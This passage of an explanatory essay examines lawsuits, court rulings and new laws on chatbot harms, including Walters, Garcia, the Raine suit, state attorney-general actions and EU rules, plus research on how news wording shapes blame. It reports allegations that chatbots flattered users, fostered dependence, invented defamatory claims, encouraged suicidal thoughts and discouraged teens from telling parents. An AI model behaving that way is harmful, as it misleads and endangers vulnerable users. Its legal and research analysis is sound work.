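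Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably have understood the summary as describing actual facts about him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason decided that he couldn't and ended the case without a trial. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. He had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT's output is sometimes made up. Cason concluded that a reasonable user like him "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'" without trying to verify it. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

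Cason's test was based on a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl's position was unusual because he sat on the foundation's board, which gave him good reason to doubt the accusation and an easy way to check it. OpenAI would have had a much harder case to defend if the reader had never used ChatGPT and had repeated the story to Walters's neighbours.

It is also unclear how much the disclaimers contributed to the outcome. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone can defeat a claim like this, nobody will be able to win one. Walters had made a similar objection in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway.

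Research on reliance gives some reason to treat Riehl's two kinds of warning differently. ChatGPT's admission that it couldn't open the link applied to the answer he was about to read, like the hedges that helped people in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes is more like the text about ChatGPT's limits that did little to help Puppart and Aru's students. So Cason's decision has better support where it relies on the specific warnings. Ruth's chatbot gave her no specific warning. If a general notice appeared at the bottom of the screen, it probably didn't affect her beliefs, although a court could still hold that it should have.

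Cason had two other reasons for ruling against Walters. Walters had admitted that he lost nothing, and he hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this reasoning would make developers liable for every mistake, however hard they had tried to prevent it. OpenAI's expert had described its precautions as industry-leading, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Goldman adds that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard. Each reason was enough to decide the case, so another judge could agree with the result without accepting Cason's view of what readers understand.

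### A boy who allegedly thought a character was real

Families who sue over a death usually claim strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Cason's answer to Walters's negligence argument wouldn't defeat such a claim. But the family first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleges that he became addicted to the app and that its design led to his death. She also says a therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

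In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but she allowed most of the claims to continue. A judge considering such a request assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what Sewell believed or why he died.

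Courts generally don't treat ideas, information or words as products. In earlier cases that Conway discusses, judges refused to apply product liability to the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway drew the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included no age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

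The last example shows how hard the distinction is to apply. According to Garcia, the characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem nervous, which is a design choice but also consists of words. Sycophancy is similarly hard to classify. A company can measure and adjust it across millions of conversations, but each user sees only a sentence that agrees with them. Ruth would have trouble claiming that the sentence about her calf was itself a defective product, but she might do better arguing that the company designed a chatbot that sounded certain and didn't ask follow-up questions.

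Garcia's case also depended on what the companies knew about their users' beliefs. She alleges that Google employees had warned, before Character.AI existed, that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" from an LLM, because people are used to language that comes from someone who means it. She says Sewell did this. Conway held that, on these allegations, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, and so owed a duty to reduce it.

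To claim that Character.AI had deceived its users, Garcia had to allege that Sewell was actually misled. Conway noted that Garcia had alleged he thought the characters were real, partly because he was too young to understand otherwise, but had not specifically alleged that he thought a therapist character held a real licence. Conway let the claim continue because of the app's human-like design.

That belief would have been hard to prove at trial. Garcia cites a journal entry in which her son wrote that he and the character both became depressed when they were apart. This suggests that he thought the character had feelings, but people can talk that way about a chatbot they know is software, as participants in the month-long study of Day did. A claim of defective design doesn't require such a mistake. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot made people more attached to it even though most of them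 still thought AI assistants weren't conscious.

Because the user was a child, Garcia's failure-to-warn claim depended as much on her own beliefs about Character.AI as on her son's. Under Florida law, a failure to warn can't be the legal cause of an injury if the plaintiff never read the available warnings or already knew about the danger. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged that she usually read software warnings or used parental controls. Conway knew of no authority for such a requirement and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks.

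### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants mainly argued that Character.AI's output is speech and that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive it. Conway agreed that a company may assert its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" count as speech, and that she wasn't prepared to hold that they do "at this stage". She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI.

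The free-speech group FIRE disagrees, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway started by assuming LLM output isn't expressive. FIRE argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, and that the output conveys those decisions to the user.

This is a reasonable account of how a model comes to write as it does. But a company that argued that its chatbot's output expresses the company's choices would find it harder to disown a harmful reply by saying that the user was directing the chatbot.

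### What Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI each need to prove

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. They write that ChatGPT had made clear it was "more friend than search engine". In one message they quote, it compared itself favourably with his brother and called itself his friend.

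The lawyers blame features of GPT-4o, including its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards. OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. From May 2024, the guidelines required it to keep talking to users about mental health, encourage them to seek support, and not end the conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says in its court filing that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

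The two sides disagree about how representative the quoted messages are. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint used selected parts of the chats, which need more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

In California, the parents can prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer expectations test, jurors ask whether ChatGPT was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other test, they weigh the design's risks against its benefits. The state's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the first test is for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and that experts may not tell jurors what ordinary consumers expect in such cases. A jury using the first test might therefore never hear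 about the research on what people believe about chatbots.

Many people have everyday experience of chatbots, but not of how their safeguards hold up over thousands of messages. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer exchanges. If those figures are right, a parent who tried a few worrying questions would have been reassured. This helps the parents' claim that OpenAI failed to warn them. It could also help them under the consumer expectations test, unless the court decides the matter is too technical for ordinary experience.

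Under this test, a product that failed in 2025 might pass a few years later without becoming any safer, because consumers come to expect less as news of chatbot failures spreads. The alternative test avoids this problem because it compares the design with what the company could have built.

OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. As quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, it blames his "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among other things, and says its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if it was too extraordinary for the company to foresee and was the sole cause of the harm. The parents have a strong argument that OpenAI could foresee this use, since it wrote rules for exactly this kind of conversation.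 But writing those rules was also an attempt to reduce the danger, and the jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI did enough.

Even foreseeable misuse can count as the user's own fault and reduce what the family receives. OpenAI allows for this by saying that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". Jurors would compare Adam with a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, not with a careful adult. If a court accepted that a lonely 16-year-old would naturally believe the chatbot was his friend, it would find it hard to call him careless for acting on that belief.

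OpenAI also cites a term against relying on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". This warns against the oracle belief. It would be relevant if Adam had trusted a wrong answer in his chemistry homework, but it doesn't warn users or parents that someone might grow attached to ChatGPT and withdraw from other people.

The parents therefore need the court to accept both that their son reasonably saw ChatGPT as a friend and that it is a product whose maker chose how friendly it would be. Both can be true, just as a doll can be a child's friend and a company's product. OpenAI needs the court to see ChatGPT as a tool that Adam used against its instructions. But OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals suggests that Adam should have followed ChatGPT's advice, at least when the advice was to get help from a person.

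Air Canada lost because Rivers saw the chatbot as the airline's tool. OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT was, in the relevant sense, Adam's.

### The position in December 2026

No jury will answer these questions in Garcia's case, because the sides settled before trial. No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury yet. Conway's order remains important, but it is a trial judge's early decision about allegations, and judges in California don't have to follow it.

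On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, Harrison Dupré reports. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, so anyone with an unsettled claim will probably have to compete with its other creditors. Suing Google could therefore become more important to them. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable for supplying part of a defective product and for knowingly helping Character.AI, and another court could do the same. Google denied both claims.

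Most of the cases against OpenAI are now in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve of them on 3 February into one coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, and recommended San Francisco as its location. OpenAI supported the plan, but Adam Raine's father and the bank that brought another of the suits opposed it. Murphy set no trial date and paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over.

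The lawyers who asked for coordination had proposed the title "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Murphy instead titled the cases as product liability cases, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In their petition, the lawyers attribute much of the harm to users' belief that ChatGPT is a friend. They argue that a human-like design can lead users to treat ChatGPT as a therapist or close friend, and that this confusion can worsen or contribute to mental illness. They also say that chatbots can cause psychosis, which goes beyond the medical evidence.

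OpenAI said in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). By June, the company faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). One of the plaintiffs that month was a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Several states have also sued.

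Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental health problems and that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. The lawyers say ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with a loved one who had died and Works's wish for an authoritative source of information.

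If Works's case depends on the oracle belief, OpenAI's term against relying on its chatbot's output could be a more direct defence against him than against the Raines. Works could reply, as Walters did, that a company shouldn't escape liability just by attaching a disclaimer to everything.

OpenAI and other companies may also invoke Section 230, part of a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. In Garcia, though, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, and Conway's order didn't rule on Section 230. The defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, since the company's own model writes the replies. A company could still argue that the harmful part came from the user's prompts or a website's text.

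### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants won't first have to establish that a chatbot is one. They will have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. The injury can be psychological if doctors recognise it as a medical condition.

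A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This test resembles the consumer expectations test, but it is based on what the public has a right to expect, which can be more than people actually expect. The standard therefore need not fall when bad news about chatbots lowers people's expectations.

Warnings will also protect companies less. The directive's preamble states that a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. It also treats some misuse as foreseeable use, including misuse that can be expected of children. A company can't exclude its liability through its terms of use, although a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If a chatbot's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that it was defective or that the defect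 caused the harm, a court can presume either point once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

Chatbots already on the market when these rules take effect will stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Companies update chatbots constantly, so courts may have to decide when an update amounts to a new product.

The directive also leaves a gap that could matter to someone like Ruth because, according to its preamble, information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a wrong diagnosis. Ruth could answer that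 a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can ask whether she has just spent a night on a coach, and that its failure to ask was the defect.

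## What regulators assume that users believe

Courts decide after a harm what the user should have understood, but lawmakers and regulators write rules in advance for millions of users, so they have to guess what those users will get wrong. Some rules are for people who might mistake a chatbot for a human or a friend, some for people who might mistake it for a health professional, and some for parents who might assume it is safe for a child.

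### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet people's social needs, for example by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship" over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company describes it, so it probably covers ChatGPT. But according to the California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025), the deployer has to notify adults that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human".

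The New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of these. Yet most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had used AI for companionship had used a general-purpose chatbot. A company that markets its chatbot as a tool might therefore avoid New York's rules about companions, whatever its users believe.

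Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. It makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. These rules differ a good deal in who gets a notice and when:

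| Rule | Who gets a notice | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Adults whom the chatbot could mislead, and all known minors | Every three hours for known minors |
| New York | All users of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours |
| European Union | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction |
| China's draft | Everyone | At first use, at login and when a user seems dependent, plus a reminder to pause after two hours |

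Few conversations last long enough to trigger New York's second notice. Someone who talked to a companion for two hours every night would see about 30 notices in 60 hours of conversation each month.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also wants the repeated notice to interrupt long sessions. Her announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists it under "Interrupt extended use". A break could help even someone who knows they are talking to an AI. But if the aim is to get users to take a break, suggesting that they go to bed or call a friend might work better than telling them they are talking to an AI.

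A notice that a chatbot isn't human is most useful when people can't otherwise tell. Florida's attorney general points out that in a 2025 experiment, participants identified an OpenAI model as the human more often than the actual human. But they were chatting with two strangers and had to guess which one was human, whereas people who open ChatGPT know it's a chatbot. Mistakes are more likely on a social network, where a chatbot's messages can appear among those of real people, though even there a label can fail, as it did for Thongbue Wongbandue.

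Most people who are attached to a chatbot know that it isn't human. Ruth could read every evening that she isn't communicating with a human, agree, and still believe that the chatbot would have told her if it were worried about her leg. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* (2025) describes the bill's aim as reducing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". People can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot that they know is software, so the notice for adults does little to achieve that aim. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that a reminder could even make things worse for some isolated users.

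A notice about how the company has set up the chatbot might do more, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The company behind a companion app could similarly tell users that the chatbot is instructed to express affection, or that nobody will notice if they fall ill. It is unclear whether this would help someone who is already attached to the chatbot.

### Taking a chatbot for a doctor

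California's AB 489, also in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers and deployers to use words, in advertising or in the chatbot itself, that imply a licensed human professional is giving the health advice. Illinois went further in August 2025, when it banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may not let an AI make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

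AB 489 deals with a kind of deception that people are already fairly good at noticing, as participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* were when a chatbot posed as a counsellor. But a chatbot can also sound authoritative without mentioning a licence, as Ruth's did, and AB 489 wouldn't have required any change to its reply.

The Illinois law applies even when the client knows that the therapist is a program, so it doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. But it may be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that comforts a sad user without calling it therapy. If companies respond by having their chatbots refuse such conversations, people who can't afford a therapist could lose some support. Young people at risk of psychosis, who are more likely than others to see AI as a therapist, might lose a source of comfort or a source of delusions, depending on the chatbot.

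Florida has used its general consumer protection law against advertising that may encourage the oracle belief. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage people's health. It also cites Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. An honest advertisement could reach people before they form the belief, which a small warning beneath an answer can't do.

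Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites Bean and colleagues' trial as showing that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves, but the models did far better without a human user. This difference matters for a claim about deception because an advertisement could describe a model's medical knowledge accurately and still mislead people about how much the model would help them.

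### Treating a chatbot as safe for anyone

In several rules, regulators assume that users in a crisis won't protect themselves or that parents will underestimate the risks of chatbots. Parents might, for example, let a child use a chatbot for homework much as they would a calculator.

California and New York require deployers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect when users express such thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. California also requires measures to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. These duties apply whether the user sees the chatbot as a tool, a friend or an oracle, so they depend less on the user's beliefs than a notice does.

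The difference between the two states could matter because a chatbot might give the number of a crisis line and then continue a dangerous conversation. A law that required only referrals wouldn't prevent that.

Deployers in California have to publish their protocols and file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes the number of crisis referrals they made, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, or that a company has become better at detecting those who are.

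Californians can sue under their state's AI companion law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. New York's penalty is up to $15,000 a day, so the maximum for a year-long violation would be about $5.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The attorney general can also ask a court for other remedies.

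For minors, California requires deployers to take steps to prevent sexually explicit material, in addition to giving the repeated notices, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. These duties apply only when the deployer knows a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age may have fewer duties than one that does. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check. Stricter checks would close this gap, but many adults would then have to prove their age before they could ask about something private.

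Lawmakers have found it harder to regulate chatbot design. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required deployers to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from offering users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, the state's psychiatric association supported that version and industry groups opposed it. The final law dropped the rule about rewards. A New York bill of January 2026 would prohibit chatbot features considered unsafe for minors, and two US senators proposed in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors.

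### The states' case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act without new laws because every state already prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot this year, against Character.AI's maker, and its complaint concerns the app's human-like design. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix found.

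Under Florida's law, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and leave them worse off. For this claim, the state doesn't have to prove what any particular person believed, so it avoids the problem Megan Garcia faced of having to allege that Character.AI had actually misled her son.

The states say OpenAI misled people partly through its safety claims. Florida quotes an assurance to parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and alleges that parents and others relied on such claims. The eight states add that OpenAI rated its app 12+ or 13+ and pledged more computing power to safety research than it delivered. This is an ordinary consumer case. Parents can't test how a chatbot will behave after thousands of messages, so it is reasonable for them to believe the company. A court can compare what OpenAI promised with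 what it knew.

The states also object to ChatGPT's design. Florida counts its use of "I" and its emotive language as false claims that it has human characteristics. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accuses it of "pretending to be their fake friend". Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes Arizona's concern that a user who feels supported may give ChatGPT's advice more weight than it deserves. In that case, the belief that ChatGPT is a friend would strengthen the belief that it is an oracle.

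This part of the case is harder to win, because a reasonable adult knows that ChatGPT is an AI. Florida argues that even people who know this may think they are talking to "an actual aware artificial intelligence" instead of a tool that mimics one. Some people do think so, but most don't, and a court may hesitate to treat ChatGPT's use of "I" as a false statement if it misleads only a minority. The claim is stronger for children, who may not understand what the "I" refers to.

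Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, meaning ones that cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the benefits don't outweigh. This claim doesn't require anyone to hold a mistaken belief, so it could cover an adult who understood what ChatGPT was and became dependent on it anyway. OpenAI could reply that an adult can avoid the injury by closing the app.

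Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If that is true, even parents who knew the risks would find it hard to supervise their children.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also ask for limits on self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request comes from a separate complaint about autonomous agents and has little to do with what users believe.

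OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and said that "no system can be perfect". It also wants states to make policies for the whole AI industry instead of a single company. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune reports that all of the incidents in the October lawsuits may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

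Making ChatGPT safer would weaken the case for ordering OpenAI to change its design, but wouldn't settle whether earlier advertisements were false. OpenAI's point about imperfection also answers only part of the complaint, because the states need to show that OpenAI made ChatGPT sound safer than it was, not that it should have been perfect.

These lawsuits concentrate on children and teenagers. New York and California are leading a separate investigation of OpenAI that also covers older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI says it is cooperating. Assurances about parental controls don't apply to a widow who lives alone, so investigators will have to ask different questions about users like Ruth.

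### The federal inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC was concerned that chatbots that imitate human feelings could lead children and teenagers to trust and form relationships with them. It asked how the companies test for harm, make money from engagement, and inform users and parents of the risks.

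The FTC conducted the inquiry under a power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting any company of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published findings or brought a case as a result. The companies' answers could still be valuable, because companies can see how a user's behaviour changes over months, while most outside researchers have to rely on surveys and short trials.

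### Disclosure, design duties and adult choice

The best argument for disclosure is that it costs little and leaves people free to decide. It may save a few users from a serious mistake, and a regulator can easily check whether the notice is there. But even if the notice doesn't change what users believe, it could affect whom people blame after an injury. SB 243 doesn't relieve companies of their other legal duties, but a company can still point out that it told the user the truth every day, and a juror may think the user should have listened.

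Rules about how chatbots are designed can protect people whatever they believe. If the estimate from Kirk and colleagues' trial held for a million people, about 43,000 more would show signs of growing dependence after a month with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. However, the trial found no effect on participants' emotional or social health, so a regulator that required chatbots to be cold would take away something people value without clear evidence that it would make them healthier.

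A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Regulators could forbid companies to offer chatbots that make people feel guilty for leaving, or test how often a chatbot accepts a user's wrong guess. The second rule would have helped Ruth and let her keep her friendly chatbot. Companies would probably train their models to pass whatever test the regulator chose, so the regulator would have to keep changing it. In the United States, companies could also argue that such rules restrict speech, a question Judge Conway left open.

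Altman made the case for choice more bluntly when he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Bird answered that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Adults are free to take up dangerous sports, and many users of AI companions understand the risks better than the people who want to protect them. But the argument for choice is weaker for a child or someone in a manic episode, and it doesn't justify a company hiding a risk from the people who are supposed to be choosing it.

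One compromise would be to give everyone a cautious version of a chatbot by default and let adults switch to a warmer or less restricted one. This would respect most adults' wishes without requiring them to understand how a chatbot works. But the people most attached to a chatbot would probably be the first to switch.

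## How news coverage describes chatbots and assigns responsibility

Few people read a legal complaint or a court order. Most people, including future jurors, hear about chatbot cases from the news, and often see only the headline. A headline has room for about ten words, so its writer usually has to choose whether to make the chatbot, the company or the user the subject of the sentence. A journalist covering Ruth's case could write any of these:

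| Subject | Headline | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Chatbot tells widow her blood clot is a pulled muscle | The company that built the chatbot, and the coach journey Ruth didn't mention |
| Company | AI company releases chatbot that misses widow's blood clot | What Ruth typed, and her decision not to check the answer |
| User | Widow trusts chatbot about swollen leg, suffers clot in lung | The chatbot's mistake, and the company that built it |

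All three are accurate, but readers who saw only the last might think Ruth had been foolish, and those who saw only the first might forget that a company was involved.

Real headlines vary in the same way. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) cites a June 2025 New York Times headline, "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", which mentions users and answers but no company. A Guardian headline that Carro and Lagnado cite states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, then attributes to his family's lawyer the claim that OpenAI "knew it was broken".

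### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

Linguists use the term "agentive framing" for wording that makes the AI the grammatical doer, as in "the chatbot recommended". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether this wording affects blame. An earlier experiment gave them some reason to expect that it would. In that experiment, people blamed a woman more for a fire, and wanted her to pay more, when they read that she had toppled a candle than when they read that the candle had toppled.

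Petersen and Almor had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, which used agentive language, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, a company had created Dr. A.I., and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. On average, they gave the company 71, the AI 49 and the patients 42.

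Among students with little experience of AI, those who read the agentive version held the AI more responsible, but there was no such effect among more experienced students. Perhaps wording has more influence on people who don't already have a clear mental model of a system, because they form one from the wording.

The result for the company is less clear. According to Petersen and Almor's statistical model, which includes students' experience with AI, agentive framing made students hold the company less responsible. But the raw average was slightly higher for the agentive version (72) than for the other (69). Many students gave the company exactly 50 or 100, so the averages describe their answers poorly, and a model can show a pattern that averages don't.

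If the statistical models for the AI and the company coded the two versions in the same way, the signs of the published statistics suggest that agentive framing increased the responsibility that students with no AI experience assigned to the company, and reduced it only among more experienced students. That would fit the averages better than the paper's conclusion that agentive framing reduced the company's responsibility among all students. The versions also differed in more than grammar, because only the agentive one called the recommendation an error. The study is therefore weak evidence that agentive framing protects companies.

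*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found no measurable effect on whom people held responsible. In it, 815 Americans read seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer one said "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for harm in short stories, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.

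The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one.

A value of 1 means the data support both hypotheses equally. Hou and colleagues counted values above 3 as moderate evidence that the wording had no effect, and values between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive.

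| Whose responsibility | LLMs and recommendation systems together | LLMs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | 6.67 | 2.64 |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 |
| AI | 7.32 | 2.82 |

For someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the Bayes factor of 7.32 would mean an 88% chance of no effect on the AI's ranking. For LLMs alone, the Bayes factor of 2.82 would mean only a 74% chance, so the experiment leaves more doubt about chatbots than the combined results suggest. The experiment could also have missed a very small effect.

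Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about the dangers of AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. These readers came to view AI's effect on society less favourably and to have less confidence in safety testing. However, there was moderate evidence that their rankings of the user and the developer did not change. Reading general articles about AI may have little effect on whom people hold responsible for a particular harm, however the articles are worded.

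The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Petersen and Almor changed the description of the harm itself, while Hou and colleagues changed only what people had read beforehand. A news story about an injury is more like the description in Petersen and Almor's experiment.

Neither experiment can rule out an effect that builds up over years. Most people have already read many times that AI "thinks" or "decides", so eight more pages would add little. The participants who read the plainer version had seen such language before too, which would shrink any difference between the groups. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that saying "the AI decided" may shift responsibility away from companies, but says researchers still need controlled, long-term studies of such wording.

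### What the coverage contains

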